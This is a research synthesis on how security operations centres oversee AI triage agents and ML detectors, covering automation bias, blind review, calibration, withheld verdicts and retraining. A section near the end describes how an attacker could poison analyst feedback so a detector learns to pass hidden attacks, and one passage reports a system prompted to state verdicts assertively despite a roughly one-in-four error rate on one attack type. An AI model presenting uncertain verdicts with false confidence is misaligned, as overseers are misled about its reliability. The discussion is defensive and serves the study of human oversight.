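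So catching each extra attack takes about two hours of reading, plus the time spent following up nine false alarms. A company might well accept that to keep an intruder from using a stolen password to get into its network. Under the trial's scoring rule, automatic closure scores slightly higher, with 19 points for the 20 "harmless" e-mails in a queue compared with 18.5 for advised review. Advised review would score higher if catching an attack were worth more than about five points instead of four, not counting the analysts' time.

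The agent's real miss rate matters as much as the cost of an attack. Its perfect record on the 93 e-mails is weak evidence of a low miss rate because only 11 were attacks. An agent with a recall of just 76% would still catch all 11 about one time in 20. Bono says that a recall of 80% is close to what Microsoft measured internally on large samples. If a later version reached 95%, it would miss only six of the 120 attacks. Analysts who reviewed its "harmless" verdicts would catch about three of those six, spending roughly eight hours per attack caught. A SOC can estimate its own agent's miss rate by auditing a random sample of closed e-mails. If the auditors see the agent's verdicts, the share of attacks they recognise in the sample may be closer to 54% than to 83%.

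The planted errors probably make human review look more effective than it would be in practice. They were attacks that the agent had recognised before Bono reversed its verdict, whereas the attacks it misses on its own are likely to look more harmless, to people as well as to the agent. On the other hand, the participants came from outside Microsoft and didn't know its suppliers or usual correspondence. A company's own analysts might notice that an invoice comes from a supplier the company has never used.

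### From e-mails to network alerts

The trial is a vendor's study of its own product, which wasn't yet generally available. Each analyst completed only one short queue, so the trial can't show how analysts would treat the agent after months of use. The results also apply to e-mail, where the analyst can read the whole message. A flow record contains only a few statistics, so someone reviewing network traffic has less evidence to challenge a verdict with and may rely on it even more. No comparable trial with network alerts is available to test this.

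If one in 1,000 alerts that a model calls harmless is really an attack, and analysts work at the speed and hit rate of the advised group, they will spend about 56 hours on these alerts for each attack they catch. That would make full human review hard to justify on a busy network. But closing these alerts automatically is more dangerous if the team has no other way to find out what the model misses.

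### Rare attacks and tired analysts

Even the 54% may be too high for network alerts, because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this with a simulated clerical job. Each participant handled 300 e-mails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. Each participant at the 1% rate saw only three attacks, so the result depends on combining many people's answers.

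In Microsoft's trial, a fifth of the e-mails each analyst saw were attacks, as were one in 20 of those with a "harmless" verdict. In the example of 1,000 e-mails, only about 0.7% of the messages that an agent with 95% recall called harmless would be attacks. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which automation makes attacks rarer and people then become more likely to miss those that remain. Improving the agent may therefore weaken the human check on it. They also consider the possibility that someone could create these conditions deliberately. For example, an intruder could send very few attacks and wait until reviewers had stopped expecting any.

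SOC analysts face this problem while also handling many false alarms. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of the alarms were false positives, which people still had to look at. The researchers found that most of these were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the detection rule works as intended but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, one customer sold folding tables called drop tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

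Closing such an alarm is correct, but an analyst who has closed 100 of them has little reason to read the next one carefully. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that this repetitive work can lead to alarm burnout and eventually desensitisation. They cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A detection tool had raised an alarm about the malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the new tool. Staff had also disabled its ability to delete malicious files automatically.

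Pressure from customers can push analysts the other way. Some interviewees at companies that monitor other organisations' networks said that analysts there tend to report anything suspicious to avoid blame or fines. In signal detection theory terms, an analyst's threshold depends on the employer and the contract as well as on the evidence. These interviews explain how fatigue and pressure might affect decisions, but they don't measure how many attacks tired analysts miss.

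Long use of AI may also weaken the skill people need to notice its errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began working with AI support. If the same happens in a SOC, hiding the agent's verdict will no longer restore the performance analysts had before they started using the agent. Nobody has yet shown this loss of skill in security analysts, though some of them expect it.

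### What practitioners worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used language models. The researchers asked them to rate the likelihood and impact of five risks: hallucination (invented or inaccurate output), bias, drift, over-reliance, and leaks of sensitive data. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. A few participants admitted they didn't always check a model's output themselves.

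They mostly blamed human factors for this. They mentioned fatigue, time pressure, explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a person shares a decision with an AI system. One SOC manager described how the habit might develop. People find that a model works well in daily life, start using it for security, and skip one review because the output has been fine so far. They then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody realises they have delegated.

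Participants also thought that analysts with little expertise trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do. In Microsoft's trial, however, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8–9 percentage points more of the attacks than others did. Bono attributes this to junior staff spending more of their working day on reported e-mails, so recent practice may matter more than seniority. The trial didn't report whether junior analysts were also less likely to accept a false verdict, so it doesn't settle whether they trust automated suggestions more.

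Because over-reliance leads to missed attacks, most participants wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. One security chief summed up the change in priorities as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." But more false positives would add to the workload that tires analysts and makes them quick to dismiss alarms. A model tuned this way would flag more attacks, but the SOC would benefit only if its analysts still read the alerts carefully.

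Many participants also wanted models to give reasons and sources so that analysts could check them. Research that Liu and Gao review suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact log entry would probably help more than a persuasive paragraph. Analysts may also find it hard to challenge a model's reasons if they can't state their own. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their workplace, and asked them for a verdict and a justification. As they report in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 83% of the decisions were correct, but correct justifications were rare. (This figure covers both true and false alarms, so it isn't comparable with the 83% of attacks that the control group caught in Microsoft's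 trial.)

The practitioners were much less interested in bias and drift. Many dismissed bias outright, and one argued that a technical system isn't biased unless somebody builds the bias in. An engineer worried that a model might favour common threats over rare and sophisticated ones, but felt unable to do anything because the vendor controls the training data. Most participants linked drift to changing attacks and generally considered it manageable. One security chief said the attacks on their organisation had hardly changed in five to ten years, but that doesn't account for changes in ordinary traffic.

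The study covers opinions about language models, and its participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe. The researchers also supplied the list of risks, which may have made some risks seem more important. Still, the participants' lack of interest in bias matters because they are the people who would have to notice it.

The word "bias" may be part of the problem. One manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble stolen data leaving the network. The manager saw this as a lack of context, but it counts as bias in the sense used here because it is a systematic error that affects one kind of traffic. Telling the model about the backup schedule would stop those alerts, but it wouldn't show whether the model makes the same mistake with a night-shift team that sends large files to a hospital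 abroad.

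## Arranging review so that people catch errors

A security team can decide when analysts see a model's verdict, what they see with it and what they learn afterwards. Researchers have tested few of these choices on security analysts, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, fact-checking and finance.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

The simplest change is to hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has reached one. The analyst reads the alert and the records, decides whether to close or escalate, and writes a one-line reason. The software then shows the agent's verdict. The analyst may change the decision, but the software keeps both versions.

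Research cited by Liu and Gao found that people are less likely to over-rely on AI if they are asked to decide before they see its suggestion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found such over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made significantly more mistakes than a control group that saw none. Among those who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and people recruited online got 76% wrong.

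Letting people revise their decisions after seeing the AI's advice can undo the benefit of deciding first. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first, yet more than half of their switches to the AI's side of the cut-off were harmful. If an analyst's first decision differs from the agent's verdict, a colleague could make the final decision so that the analyst doesn't reconsider alone. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) warn in *ContextBuddy* that delaying advice can instead make people ignore good advice, especially experienced analysts who distrust AI.

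Reviewers also take longer when they decide before seeing the AI's verdict. In Bono's trial at Microsoft, people without the agent's verdicts spent about 0.6 minutes more on each harmless e-mail, which would add about an hour to a queue of 100. A team that doesn't have time to do this for every alert could do it only for alerts about its most important machines.

### A blind second review

In a blind second review, another analyst judges a random sample of finished alerts without seeing what the agent or the first analyst concluded. The sample should include both closed and escalated alerts, so that the second analyst can't infer the verdict from an alert's presence in it. A third person settles disagreements.

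If two blind reviewers made independent errors at the control group's rate in Bono's trial, both would miss an attack about 3% of the time (0.17 × 0.17). If both saw a false "harmless" verdict and made independent errors at the advised group's rate, both would miss it about 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46). The true rate would probably be higher, because the same verdict would mislead them both. Blind reviewers' errors aren't fully independent either, since an attack that looks harmless to one person will often look harmless to another.

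If a SOC closes 1,000 alerts a week and a second analyst reviews 50 of them for ten minutes each, this takes about eight hours. The review can catch only about one in 20 of the missed attacks, so it is mainly useful for showing the team what kinds of mistakes it makes.

A second reviewer who isn't meant to see the first verdict should start from the original alert and search results, not the ticket. Deleting the verdict field isn't enough, because the rest of the ticket can still reveal the verdict. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts filed the Companion's draft text unchanged on 35 of 108 tickets and deleted its statement of uncertainty on 26. Someone reading those tickets later would see the agent's account under an analyst's name, sometimes without the statement of uncertainty.

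### Showing evidence instead of a conclusion

A display can also present the evidence and leave the conclusion to the analyst. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied how 208 crowdworkers used evidence in fact-checking. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

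Participants overwhelmingly called the documents the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI gave an explanation, and people who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened linked sources only 22–28% of the time, which is a good reason to put log records on the same screen as the alert.

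The researchers originally asked participants whether each claim was true. In the first three pilot sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them pay attention to it. A SOC that wants independent judgments should therefore ask analysts whether an alert is an attack, not whether they accept the agent's verdict.

Singh and colleagues tested ContextBuddy, an assistant whose display doesn't recommend a verdict. For each alert, it selects which groups of flow features to show, such as packet counts or payload information, which it learned to do from simulated analysts. The display uses SHAP to show how each feature counts for or against each type of traffic. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts under each of three conditions.

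| Features shown | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only those ContextBuddy chose | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| ContextBuddy's choice, with the option to see all | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

Showing participants selected features instead of all of them raised the number of correct answers from 34 to 45 out of 52. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers were for false alarms from the underlying classifier. No participant judged these false alarms correctly when all the features were on screen. Participants always did the third condition last, so fatigue may partly explain its poor result.

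The study compares selected evidence with full evidence, so it can't show whether leaving out a recommendation helped. Experts may benefit less from selected evidence because they already know which features matter. If the assistant omits an important clue, the reviewer may have no way of noticing.

In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

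### Four ways to explain an alert

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on an alert. One was a bar showing the AI's confidence, and another was a written reason of two or three sentences. A third was a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation. For example, it might say that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address weren't on a list of known threats. The fourth combined the confidence bar with a written reason that people could open.

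Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. They classified each alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
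| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Bar and optional reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The combined display did significantly better than the bar or the written reason alone, but its lead over the counterfactual could be due to chance. Written reasons were the quickest to use, though Rajhans found that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was wrong, so the better displays may have led people to accept correct advice without helping them catch errors. The combined display also scored highest for "trust calibration", but that score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation and doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. Participants spent only about 20 seconds on each alert, too little time for a real log search. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the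 resulting design advice as preliminary.

### How likely an attack must be to justify escalation

A confidence score is more useful if the analyst knows how high it has to be before an alert is worth escalating. Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack. Closing it does harm only if it is an attack, so the expected cost is *p* × *C*(miss). Escalating it wastes effort only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm). Escalation is the cheaper choice when

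(1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm) < *p* × *C*(miss)

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*(false alarm) ÷ (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss))

If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, chance of being a real attack. That includes an alert that is 98% likely to be harmless. If a miss is only ten times as bad, perhaps because the machine holds nothing valuable, the threshold rises to about 9%.

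The formula assumes that investigators recognise every attack that reaches them. If they recognise only a share *s*, escalation prevents only that share of the harm, and *C*(miss) becomes *s* × *C*(miss). With *s* at 0.54 and a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is about 1.8%. The formula also treats each alert separately, but a false alarm does more harm on a busy day, when it takes time away from other alerts.

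### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the alerts it scores at 2% are attacks. Suppose a model gives 10,000 alerts a score of 2%, but only 0.1% of them are attacks. Under the 1% rule, the team escalates them all and gets 9,990 false alarms and ten attacks. Closing them all would have missed the ten attacks, which is as harmful as 1,000 false alarms, or about a tenth of the harm from escalating them.

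Large errors of this kind are likely when engineers train a model on far more attacks than a live network contains. Suppose half the training examples were attacks, and the model gives an alert a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one live alert in 1,000 is an attack, the odds need correcting:

corrected odds = 9 × (1 ÷ 999) ≈ 0.009

That is a probability of about 0.9%, so an alert scored at 90% falls just below the 1% threshold. The correction is valid only if attacks and harmless traffic each look the same as they did in training, and drift can change that.

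A team can check calibration by labelling a random sample of alerts with similar scores, but low probabilities require large samples. If reviewers find ten attacks among 1,000 alerts scored at about 1%, the 95% interval for the true share of attacks is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) set out to test how displaying confidence affects triage, but all their analysts were simulated. Each simulated analyst followed a fixed rule on alerts from UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled traffic. The rules represented a display without confidence scores, one with uncalibrated scores, and one with calibrated scores and a threshold based on a cost ratio of ten. The table gives the results for a random forest.

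| Simulated rule | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate at 50%, uncalibrated | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Escalate at 70%, uncalibrated | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Escalate at 9.1%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 |

The third rule missed far fewer attacks, but it differed from the others in both calibration and threshold. A much lower threshold should catch more attacks whatever the display looks like, so the study can't show how much calibration contributed. The third rule also included a safeguard that escalated uncertain alerts (scores between 45% and 55%), but it had no effect because those scores were already above the 9.1% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a 40-person study but left it for future work.

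*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment outside network security, on housing estimates, in which showing people a model's confidence helped them match their trust to the model's reliability.

### Telling the model to sound certain

The wording of a report can hide uncertainty that a score would show. *ReGAIN* (Shajarian, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches traffic records in response to an analyst's question and has a language model write a verdict that cites those records. The researchers prompted the model to be assertive and to avoid words such as "might" and "possibly" because they wanted reports that people could act on.

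If the search returns too few good records, the system answers "undecidable" and lists what is missing. But a verdict can cite plenty of relevant records and still be wrong. Judged by the dataset's labels, the system was right every time it reported a SYN flood, an attack that opens many connections without completing them. When it reported a ping flood, which overwhelms a machine with requests to reply, the traffic was harmless in 122 of 478 cases, or about a quarter. Even so, the prompt called for the same confident tone for both kinds of attack.

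Shajarian and colleagues didn't test how this tone affects analysts. A report could be just as direct and still include the measured error rate, for example by adding that about one in four ping-flood verdicts was wrong in testing.

### When the system withholds its verdict

A system can also withhold a verdict that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the analyst. Simulations of this usually assume that people then decide as if they had no AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute breathing failure.

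Each clinician judged nine written cases, deciding whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. They did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, and 134 used a version that hid some of them and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was marked as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

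| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | Missed treatment (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the AI had withheld its prediction | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but accuracy recovered only partly. Clinicians still missed needed treatment about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. They had all confirmed that a withheld prediction didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that the patient didn't have it.

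The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the AI withheld all of its wrong predictions and few correct ones. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong and would show some of the wrong ones. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among those who hadn't. The researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

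Analysts may take "no verdict" on an alert to mean that the agent found nothing. A security operations center can reduce this risk by keeping such alerts open until somebody records a reason for closing them. It should also measure how many attacks analysts miss among these alerts.

Withholding some verdicts can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI adviser for a series of personal finance decisions. For some participants, it withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the remaining advice, apparently because they found it less tiring. Others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it usually helped. In a SOC, the same effect could make confident analysts more likely to accept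 a false verdict.

### Feedback on planted errors

Analysts who mistakenly close an alert about a real attack may not find out for months, if ever. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that without timely feedback, people can't tell whether the advice they followed was right. A SOC can provide some feedback by planting errors in the queue. A coordinator takes an old alert with a known answer and attaches a false verdict with a plausible reason. Once the analyst has decided, the software shows the correct answer and the record that contradicted the verdict. The coordinator has to intercept any escalation before it sets off a real response.

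The evidence that feedback improves later reviews is indirect. Jabbour and colleagues cite research in which people learned through experience how far to trust an AI. In Bono's trial, each analyst worked through only one queue, so the trial could not test whether feedback would have improved their work on the next.

Planting one alert in every 100 adds about 1% to the work, but its effect on analysts' expectations may matter more. If the agent wrongly clears one real attack per 1,000 alerts and the coordinator plants ten such errors per 1,000, analysts will see 11 times as many errors as the agent makes. They may then escalate too much, so the coordinator should tell them the agent's real error rate.

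Planted errors are a poor basis for ranking staff. If an analyst catches 27 out of 50, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 40% to 67%. Pooling the results for the whole team gives a better estimate and shows which kinds of false verdict people find most convincing.

### The time, skill and authority to disagree

None of these arrangements will work if reviewers have too little time to check the evidence. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a team with limited capacity. The model predicts that having people review every alert an AI flags is not the best way to detect attacks, though this result is only theoretical.

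Suppose an analyst has 480 minutes to review 200 alerts. Ten of the alerts are attacks, and nine of those are among the 100 highest-scoring alerts. If the analyst spends 2.4 minutes on every alert and recognises half the attacks, they catch five. If they instead spend 4.8 minutes on each of the top 100 and recognise 80% of the attacks there, they catch about seven. They would never see the tenth attack, so the team would still need to sample the other 100 alerts.

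Skill also affects how much harm a wrong verdict does. When the AI was wrong in Jabbour and colleagues' study, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among physicians, who have longer training. This was another exploratory comparison, but it is a reason to be cautious about giving an agent to new staff. The university SOC offered the Companion only to analysts who had worked there for at least six months.

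Reviewers also need the authority to act when they disagree with the model. They should be able to reopen an alert, reverse a block and suspend automatic closure when the model starts to fail, without first persuading the person who bought it. Managers shouldn't judge reviewers only by how many alerts they close, because that penalizes those who take time to investigate.

Managers should also check whether reviewers who overrule an agent tend to add actions or remove them. When analysts in the university SOC changed the Companion's recommendation, they always deleted the proposed action and never added or strengthened one. They may have been correcting an overcautious agent, but analysts short of time would make the same changes. A blind second review of those tickets would help show which explanation is right.

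### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these needs legal duties for high-risk systems, though these duties have not yet taken effect. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

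Most network-security models will probably fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those systems include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. But under recital 55, a component intended solely for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component. Recitals aren't binding, but they guide how the law is interpreted, and this one suggests that an intrusion detector at a power company normally wouldn't fall into this category.

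Because of the word "solely", the exemption may not apply if the same system also shuts down equipment to prevent a physical accident. A security tool could also be high-risk for a different reason, for example if an employer uses its scores to evaluate employees' behaviour at work.

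## Correcting the model and checking the correction

An analyst who overrides a verdict corrects only that case, and the model will probably make the same mistake again. Preventing this requires a change to the model, its training data or the rules around it. The right change depends on what caused the error, and any change can introduce new errors.

### Matching the repair to the fault

The times in this table are rough guides.

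| Fault | Repair | Time needed | Possible new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many false alarms or too many missed attacks | Move the threshold | Minutes | More errors of the other kind |
| A known harmless activity keeps raising alerts | Add an exception | Minutes to hours | Attacks that fit the exception pass |
| The model misses a known attack | Add a detection rule | Hours to days | False alarms on similar harmless traffic |
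| The model relies on a shortcut | Remove the feature and retrain | Days | The model picks up another shortcut or loses useful information |
| The training data lacks some users or attacks | Collect new data and retrain | Weeks to months | The new data contains new shortcuts |
| Training labels are wrong | Relabel and retrain | Days to weeks | Reviewers make new mistakes |
| Traffic has drifted | Retrain on recent data | Days | The model stops recognising old attacks |
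| The model does more harm than good | Withdraw it | Minutes, if a fallback exists | Attacks that only this model caught now pass |

Moving the threshold is quick, but it helps only if attacks generally score higher than harmless traffic. In the earlier VPN example, travelling staff might score 0.90 and the attacker on home broadband 0.20. Any threshold that catches the attacker also flags the staff, so the team has to deal with the shortcut. Removing the VPN feature may not be enough. In the netUnicorn experiments, collecting better data was more effective.

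The danger of an exception depends on how broad it is. The company whose model mistook nightly backups for data theft could exempt every large encrypted transfer after midnight, or only transfers from the backup server to the storage provider between 1 and 3 a.m. An intruder could exploit the broad exception from any machine, but would have to take over the backup server to exploit the narrow one. The exception also needs an expiry date, because the company may change its provider and somebody else may later use the old address.

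Teams often need a quick fix before a slower one. When a model flags legitimate night-time transfers, an exception stops the false alarms immediately, and engineers can then collect more examples of these transfers and retrain the model. Afterwards, they should test the retrained model with the exception switched off to see whether the false alarms return.

### Correction without retraining

Some detectors store examples of normal behaviour and flag anything that is far from all of them. A reviewer can correct such a detector by adding an example. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari tested this in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), but they used photographs of manufactured goods, so the results may not carry over to network traffic. Their detector divides each photograph into 784 patches and measures each patch's average distance from the nine most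 similar patches in its store. The photograph's score is the largest of these averages.

When a reviewer marks a flagged photograph as normal, the software adds its patches to the store, and similar photographs immediately score lower. The test started with only ten normal photographs of each product. Corrections then closed a median of 66% of the gap between this detector and one built from the full training set, and significantly improved the results for 12 of 15 categories. A program with access to the right answers acted as the reviewer, so the test doesn't show what happens when people make mistakes.

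Corrections did less for detectors that already had plenty of examples. In six categories, adding every patch did not help or made the results worse. When the researchers added only patches that differed enough from those already stored, just one category remained significantly worse. They also tried to fix missed defects by deleting stored patches that resembled them, but this had almost no effect. On a network, the method might help a SOC silence false alarms about backups, but it would probably do little about missed attacks. A theft that resembles a backup would also score lower after the correction.

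Abbas and colleagues point out that their detector would have looked nearly perfect if they had measured its accuracy on the photographs they had just corrected, because its store now contained those photographs. A security team should likewise test a correction on traffic that wasn't used to make it.

### Active learning step by step

Retraining the model requires labels, but analysts have time to provide only a few. In active learning, the model or a selection rule picks the cases that a person labels next.

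1. The current model scores new events.
2. Software selects events near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and events unlike any in the training data.
3. Analysts label the selected events.
4. Engineers add the labels to the training data and retrain the model.
5. They test the new model and start again.

Labeling events the model is unsure about helps it separate classes it already knows. Labeling unusual events can reveal a new kind of attack, but many of these events will turn out to be harmless.

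*AI 2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) described a system that repeated this cycle every day. The system summarised each user's last 24 hours on an online platform in 24 measurements, such as money spent. It scored how unusual each user's behaviour was by averaging the results of three methods. A random forest trained on analysts' earlier labels gave each user a second score. Half of each day's review list came from the users ranked highest on the first score, and half from those ranked highest on the second. The analyst's answers went into the next day's training data.

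The researchers tested AI2 on 3.6 billion log lines covering three months. Attackers had taken over accounts, opened new ones with stolen credit cards, or abused promotional offers. The table shows how many attacks each method found over 12 weeks with 100 reviews a day.

| Method | Attacks found, of 318 |
|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour alone | 42 |
| AI2, starting without labels | 143 |
| AI2, starting with 28 days of labels | 211 |

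In the final week, with 200 reviews a day, AI2 found 86.8% of attacks, while looking only for unusual behaviour found 7.9%. The work per attack was still high. At 100 reviews a day, or 8,400 over 12 weeks, even the best version needed about 40 reviews for each attack it found.

Veeramachaneni and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 4.4% with 200 reviews a day. That rate implies that the test included at most about 4,500 harmless users a day, although the platform had hundreds of thousands of active users. At the same rate, 200,000 harmless users would produce 8,800 false alarms a day. The researchers call the 12-week test a simulation, so the labels probably came from the platform's record of reported attacks rather than from analysts judging new cases. They acknowledge that unreported attacks are labeled as legitimate activity in this record.

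In 2017, Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach presented ILAB, in which analysts label events as attacks or harmless and also sort them into families. ILAB selects some events near the boundary between the two classes and others from each family, so that the labels don't all go to one common kind of attack. They compared it with two other strategies on public labelled datasets, then used it to label flow records from a working network.

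There is still little evidence from working analysts. The power-grid trial used an operator's labels but couldn't measure missed attacks. Careful selection of examples for review isn't always necessary. Abbas and colleagues found no significant difference between reviewing photographs the model was uncertain about and reviewing randomly chosen ones, partly because the simulated reviewer worked through all the errors in either order.

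### How a 2% labelling error ruins the attack labels

Attacks are so rare that even careful reviewers can add many false attack labels to the training data. If people review 100,000 events, of which 100 are attacks, and mislabel 2% of each kind, they will label 1,998 harmless events and 98 real attacks as attacks.

| | Labelled attack | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 98 | 2 |
| 99,900 harmless events | 1,998 | 97,902 |

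Of the 2,096 attack labels, 1,998 (about 95%) are wrong. How much this harms training depends on which events are mislabeled. If the mistakes are scattered across all kinds of harmless traffic, similar events will have 49 correct labels for every wrong one, and the mistakes may have little effect on the model. If they are mostly on nightly backups, the model will learn to classify backups as attacks.

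A test that used the same labels would be nearly useless. A perfect model would flag all 100 real attacks, but 2,096 events are labelled as attacks and only 98 of those are real, so its measured recall would be under 5%. A model that reproduced the reviewers' mistakes would score much better.

Having a second person check only the attack labels adds about 2% to the work. If this person also errs 2% of the time, independently of the first reviewer, about 40 false attack labels and 96 true ones remain, so the share of attack labels that are wrong falls from 95% to 29%. The two reviewers disagree on about 1,960 events, nearly all of them harmless.

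The team then needs an adjudicator, a third person who settles the disagreements. If the adjudicator works as quickly as the first two reviewers and makes the same share of errors, they will recover about two real attacks but restore 39 false attack labels. About 45% of the attack labels would then be wrong, a higher share than if the team kept only the labels both reviewers agreed on. The adjudicator therefore needs more time or better evidence, such as the machine's other traffic that day. At five minutes each, the 1,960 disputed cases would take about 163 hours, so a team may prefer to leave most of them out of the training data.

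Real reviewers' errors are correlated. If half of the first reviewer's 1,998 mistakes are on events that any reviewer would get wrong, the second reviewer will confirm all 999 of those and about 20 of the rest. More than 90% of the remaining attack labels would still be wrong. The team can find such errors by grouping similar attack labels and asking someone who knows the network about the largest groups.

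### Labels that exist only for flagged events

Retraining on reviewed alerts can create a feedback loop that reinforces the model's errors. Suppose a network suffers 100 attacks in a month, 60 of a kind the model flags and 40 of a kind it passes. Analysts confirm the 60. If engineers treat everything the model passed as harmless, the new training data will label the other 40 attacks harmless, and retraining will make the model more likely to pass attacks of that kind.

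A bot detector can create a similar loop for human visitors. If a visitor who uses a screen reader gives up on a puzzle and the system labels them a bot, that label makes the next screen reader user more likely to get a puzzle.

To break the loop, engineers should leave unreviewed events unlabelled and add a random sample of the events the model passed, judged by people and weighted as in an audit. The sample may contain few attacks or none, so the team should also add missed attacks found through incidents and threat hunts.

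### How an attacker could corrupt feedback

An attacker who knows that analysts' decisions become training data can try to influence those decisions. For example, the attacker can produce a lot of harmless activity that looks slightly suspicious. Analysts correctly close the alerts, the model learns to pass such activity, and the attacker later hides a real attack in it. A second reviewer would find nothing wrong with the labels, because each one was right when the analyst gave it. An attacker could also take over an analyst's account or send false complaints through a form that lets users dispute a block.

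Teams can limit how much any one source affects training. If 5,000 closed alerts all concern one outside address, engineers might keep only a few. They should record who gave each label and when, so that they can retrain without a compromised account's labels. They also need a set of test attacks that everyday feedback can't change, or the same false labels could corrupt both the model and its test.

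### How people write detection rules

A detection rule that describes an attack well can catch it when the model misses it, with no need to retrain the model. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) studied 60 people, mostly master's students in cybersecurity, as they wrote rules for the detector Suricata in two-hour workshops. Participants examined recorded attacks and could test their rules as often as they liked on a few visible examples. Hidden tests then measured whether the rules also caught newer or disguised versions of the attacks and ignored other harmless traffic.

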